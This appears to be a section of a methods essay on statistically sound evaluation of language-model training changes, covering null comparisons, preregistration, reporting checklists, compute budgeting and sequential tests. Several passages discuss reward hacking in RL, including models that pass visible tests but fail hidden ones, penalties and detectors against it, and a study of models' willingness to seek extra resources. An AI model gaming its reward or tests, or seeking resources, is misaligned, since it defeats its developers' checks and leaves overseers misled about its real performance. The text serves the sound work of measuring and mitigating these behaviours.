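A team can test its whole analysis on comparisons whose result it already knows. Kaplan (2026) did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, a study of ways to run models more cheaply. Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 7 without information about which version had produced it.

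The unmodified model answered each of 220 prompts twice. Both answers came from the same distribution, so the true average difference was zero however biased the judge was. The measured difference was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08.

A second null comparison used speculative decoding to check the software for bugs. In this method, a faster model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them, under a rule that leaves the output distribution unchanged apart from rounding. A real difference in quality therefore suggests a bug, and the check revealed two during development. In the final experiment, the difference was +0.05 points for a Qwen model and −0.14 for a Llama model. The Llama interval, from −0.27 to −0.01, narrowly excludes zero, which could be due to chance or a remaining bug.

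Null comparisons can't show that a method can detect a real effect, so Kaplan included two versions of the model that skip some layers and had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier tests. The experiment detected both losses in the right order, but they were about twice as large as predicted, partly because the new prompts included harder problems. Kaplan chose an equivalence margin of 0.3 points before the experiment, so the results could not influence the standard for counting a version as equivalent to the original.

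Kaplan later adapted the method to measure how fine-tuning changes a model's dispositions, such as its willingness to seek extra resources. Forty versions answered every question on self-interest twice. Two of the 40 null intervals, which compared a version's two sets of answers, excluded zero, as expected from 95% intervals. In a positive control, training on entirely harmful medical advice lowered the share of acceptable answers by 12 points (95% interval 8 to 17). This time Kaplan did not fix the equivalence margins before measuring, so the findings of "no change" are somewhat weaker.

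A null comparison measures only the sources of noise that vary between its runs. For example, sampling twice from one model on the same server doesn't measure differences between servers, and Kaplan's scores for the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances.

For a claim about an RL recipe, the appropriate null comparison is between two groups of baseline runs with different training seeds, analyzed as if one group had used the new method. A positive control for a mitigation could be a group of models trained with the loophole closed. If their measured hack rate doesn't fall, the detector or the analysis is probably faulty.

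### A plan fixed before training

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, measures and decision rules before seeing the results. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this when they used GRPO to correct faults in their Greek reasoning model. They trained three copies with different combinations of rewards and a fourth with random rewards. The results below come from the copy with the basic rewards, except for the last row, which comes from a copy also rewarded for following instructions about language.

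| Measure | Before RL | Target fixed in advance | After RL | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without the requested final line | 24.1% | Below 10% | 2.5% | 22.1% |
| Answers leaked into the reasoning | 3.5% | At most 1.5% | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Greek questions reasoned in English on request | 44.8% | At least 60%, and a gain of 15 points | 53.9% | 44.1% |

The last result, a gain of 9.1 points on 1,000 questions, missed its target. Under their plan, Kirouane and Petrocheilos could use the word "trainable" only if the result reached the target, so they report that the behavior responds to the reward and state that the result fell short. They could easily have presented it as a success, since the gain is about four standard errors if one ignores run noise. They had also agreed to treat accuracy changes within their earlier seed range as noise, so they claim nothing from an accuracy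 gain of more than 3 points.

Before training began, they wrote 28 tests of ways to cheat or break their own reward and found three exploits in a draft of it. Such tests are useful in any RL experiment because a model that discovers an exploit during training may learn to rely on it.

Each arm had only one training seed, and preregistration doesn't replace replication. The improvement in formatting is still fairly convincing, because all three copies with real rewards ended between 2.5% and 5.6%. The result on language instructions is less certain. The copy with only the basic rewards also gained 4.0 points, so the specific reward added about 5. With one run of each, it's impossible to tell how much that difference would vary.

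### A minimum list for a mitigation claim

A report that a mitigation reduces reward hacking should contain at least the following:

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The main measure, its cutoff and the checkpoint, all fixed before training | A team with several measures can otherwise feature whichever one improved |
| The number of training seeds and, separately, evaluation seeds | "Ten seeds" may mean ten trained models or one model tested ten times |
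| The result of every run, including collapsed and restarted ones | An average can hide a few runs that hack constantly, and leaving out failures makes a recipe look stable |
| The mark for every answer to every question | Others can pair the arms, recalculate the errors and see whether a few questions produced the gain |
| A paired interval for the difference, with the unit of resampling | Separate error bars for the two arms don't show the uncertainty of their difference |
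| The number of methods, settings, checkpoints and measures tried | Nobody can correct for a search of unknown size |
| The detector's recall and false-positive rate in each arm | The model may have learned to hack in ways that the detector misses |
| Performance with the loophole closed, against a margin fixed beforehand | A model that has stopped solving problems may also stop hacking |

Most of this takes little or no extra compute. Even a team with one run per arm can report its number of training seeds. Checking the detector takes human time, because people must label responses from both arms. The marks take little storage space, since 20 models that each answer 500 problems four times produce only 40,000 ones and zeros.

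### One claim, rewritten

Suppose a paper says, "Our penalty greatly reduces reward hacking and restores honest problem solving." Using the results of the Python experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a researcher could replace that sentence with this:

> Ten training runs with the penalty and ten without used the same ten seeds. At step 120, models trained with the penalty passed all tests on 28.5% of 60 problems, compared with 1.2% for the others, a gain of 27 points (95% t-interval over seed pairs, 17 to 38; exact sign-flip p = 0.004). The share of problems where models passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones was 45 points lower with the penalty (8 to 83). Two runs with the penalty still hacked and one collapsed, while seven hacked and two collapsed without it. The intervals cover variation between training runs but not the choice of problems, and the result applies to one model with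 4 billion parameters.

This version estimates the gain in solved problems precisely enough to be useful, but the fall in apparent hacking could be anywhere from slight to nearly complete.

To complete the report, the experimenters would have to state when they chose the main measure and how many penalty strengths and other settings they tried. They would also have to publish the score on each problem, test the models with prompts that don't reveal a test, and check some of the apparent hacks by hand, because a genuine attempt at a solution can have a bug that lets it pass the visible test but fail a hidden one.

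### Spending a limited budget

RL runs on the largest models are often too expensive to repeat, and expense is the most common objection to these standards. But many published experiments are much smaller. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used about 78 GPU-hours per arm, so four more runs of each of their four arms would have taken about 1,250 GPU-hours.

More training runs are also not always the best next purchase. Suppose a team has trained three models per arm and tested each on 100 questions, with four answers per question. A training run takes 80 GPU-hours, and generating 1,000 answers takes one. With the noise levels from the earlier example of a combined standard error, the team's options are:

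| Next step | GPU-hours | Standard error of the gain | Gain detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.6 points | 7.2 points |
| One more run per arm | 160 | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| 28 more answers per question | 17 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 900 more questions | 22 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Shared seeds, if they halve the variance from run noise | 0 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

In this example, adding questions is by far the best use of money, provided that suitable questions exist. Once the team has added them, run noise accounts for three quarters of the variance, so the team should spend the rest on training runs. Before training, the team has to decide whether to use shared seeds, which may not help at all.

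Miller gives a similar calculation for a test with 198 questions. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, even unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6.

Pilot data can show where the noise comes from. In the study of dispositions, the classifier that scored the answers caused only 2% to 16% of the variability, so Kaplan concluded that adding questions would help more than improving the classifier. Kaplan's earlier study also reported how many prompts different levels of precision would require. Its 220 prompts gave a margin of error of 0.11 points on the seven-point scale. A margin of 0.05 would have required about 1,100 prompts, while a margin of 0.2 would have required only 70.

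A team can also test its method on a smaller model. If a run takes 20 GPU-hours with the smaller model and 80 with the large one, four small runs per arm use the same compute as one large run per arm. The small runs can reveal early that training is unstable or the method is useless, although the effect may differ in the large model. A team with only enough compute for one large run per arm can still publish a useful result if it limits its claim to the two models it trained.

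### Adding runs until the result is significant

A team with a promising but non-significant result may want to train a few more models and test again. If it stops as soon as the result is significant, the p-value is no longer valid, because each test gives chance another opportunity. Suppose the method has no effect and the team tests at the 5% level after each equal batch of runs. In large samples, its chance of at least one significant result is:

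| Number of tests | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false positive | 5% | 8% | 11% | 14% | 19% | 25% |

If the team could continue forever, it would eventually get a significant result with certainty.

A team can test its results more than once and keep the overall chance of a false positive near 5% by planning the tests and setting stricter thresholds in advance. In Pocock's design, which is common, a team that tests twice requires a p-value below about 0.029 each time, and a team that tests five times requires one below about 0.016.

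A two-stage test can also save computing. With a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, a conventional test needs 16 runs per arm for 80% power to detect a 2-point gain. A two-stage test needs up to 18, but the team checks the results after nine. If the gain is real, the team can stop there almost half the time, so it needs about 14 runs per arm on average. With so few runs, the team should use p-values from a t-test, and the guarantee is only approximate.

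A different kind of sequential test lets a team check after every run. Suppose 70% of runs without a mitigation hack, and the team hopes to reduce that to 20%. It starts with a score of 1. A run that doesn't hack is about 2.7 times (0.8/0.3) as likely if the mitigation works as hoped as if it does nothing, so the team multiplies the score by 2.7 for each such run. For each run that hacks, it multiplies by about 0.29 (0.2/0.7). If the mitigation does nothing, the score has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however many runs the team adds.

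In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the first four runs with the penalty were all honest, which gives a score of about 51, so this test would have stopped there. Its weakness is that the assumed hacking rate of 70% came from only ten runs. With an assumed rate of 50%, the team would have needed seven honest runs in a row. The team must also decide in advance how to count collapsed runs, which show no hacking but aren't successes either.

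A team that has already looked at its results without a plan can choose a fixed number of new runs and test only those.

### What software can do

Chandrahas's evalci library automates many of the calculations for comparing saved models. It reads result files from two common evaluation programs, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM, and uses a single command to calculate the difference between two models, a confidence interval, a p-value and the number of questions. It can also correct for all the pairwise comparisons in a table and calculate how many questions a test needs. Chandrahas checked the methods by comparing them with an established statistics library, listing every possible outcome, or running simulations. Miller notes that Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, also correctly calculates standard errors over questions.

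Teams that use such tools still have to design the experiment themselves. Evalci's power calculation gives the number of questions needed, but not the number of training runs, and Chandrahas describes no sequential tests. The library also can't correct for settings that a team tried but never entered.

Chandrahas's sample result is easy to misread. In it, one model beats another by 3.1 points, with a p-value of 0.002 and an *n* of 1,319. That *n* is the number of questions, so the result is about two saved models. To support a claim about a training recipe, *n* would have to count training runs, and there are usually fewer than ten of those.
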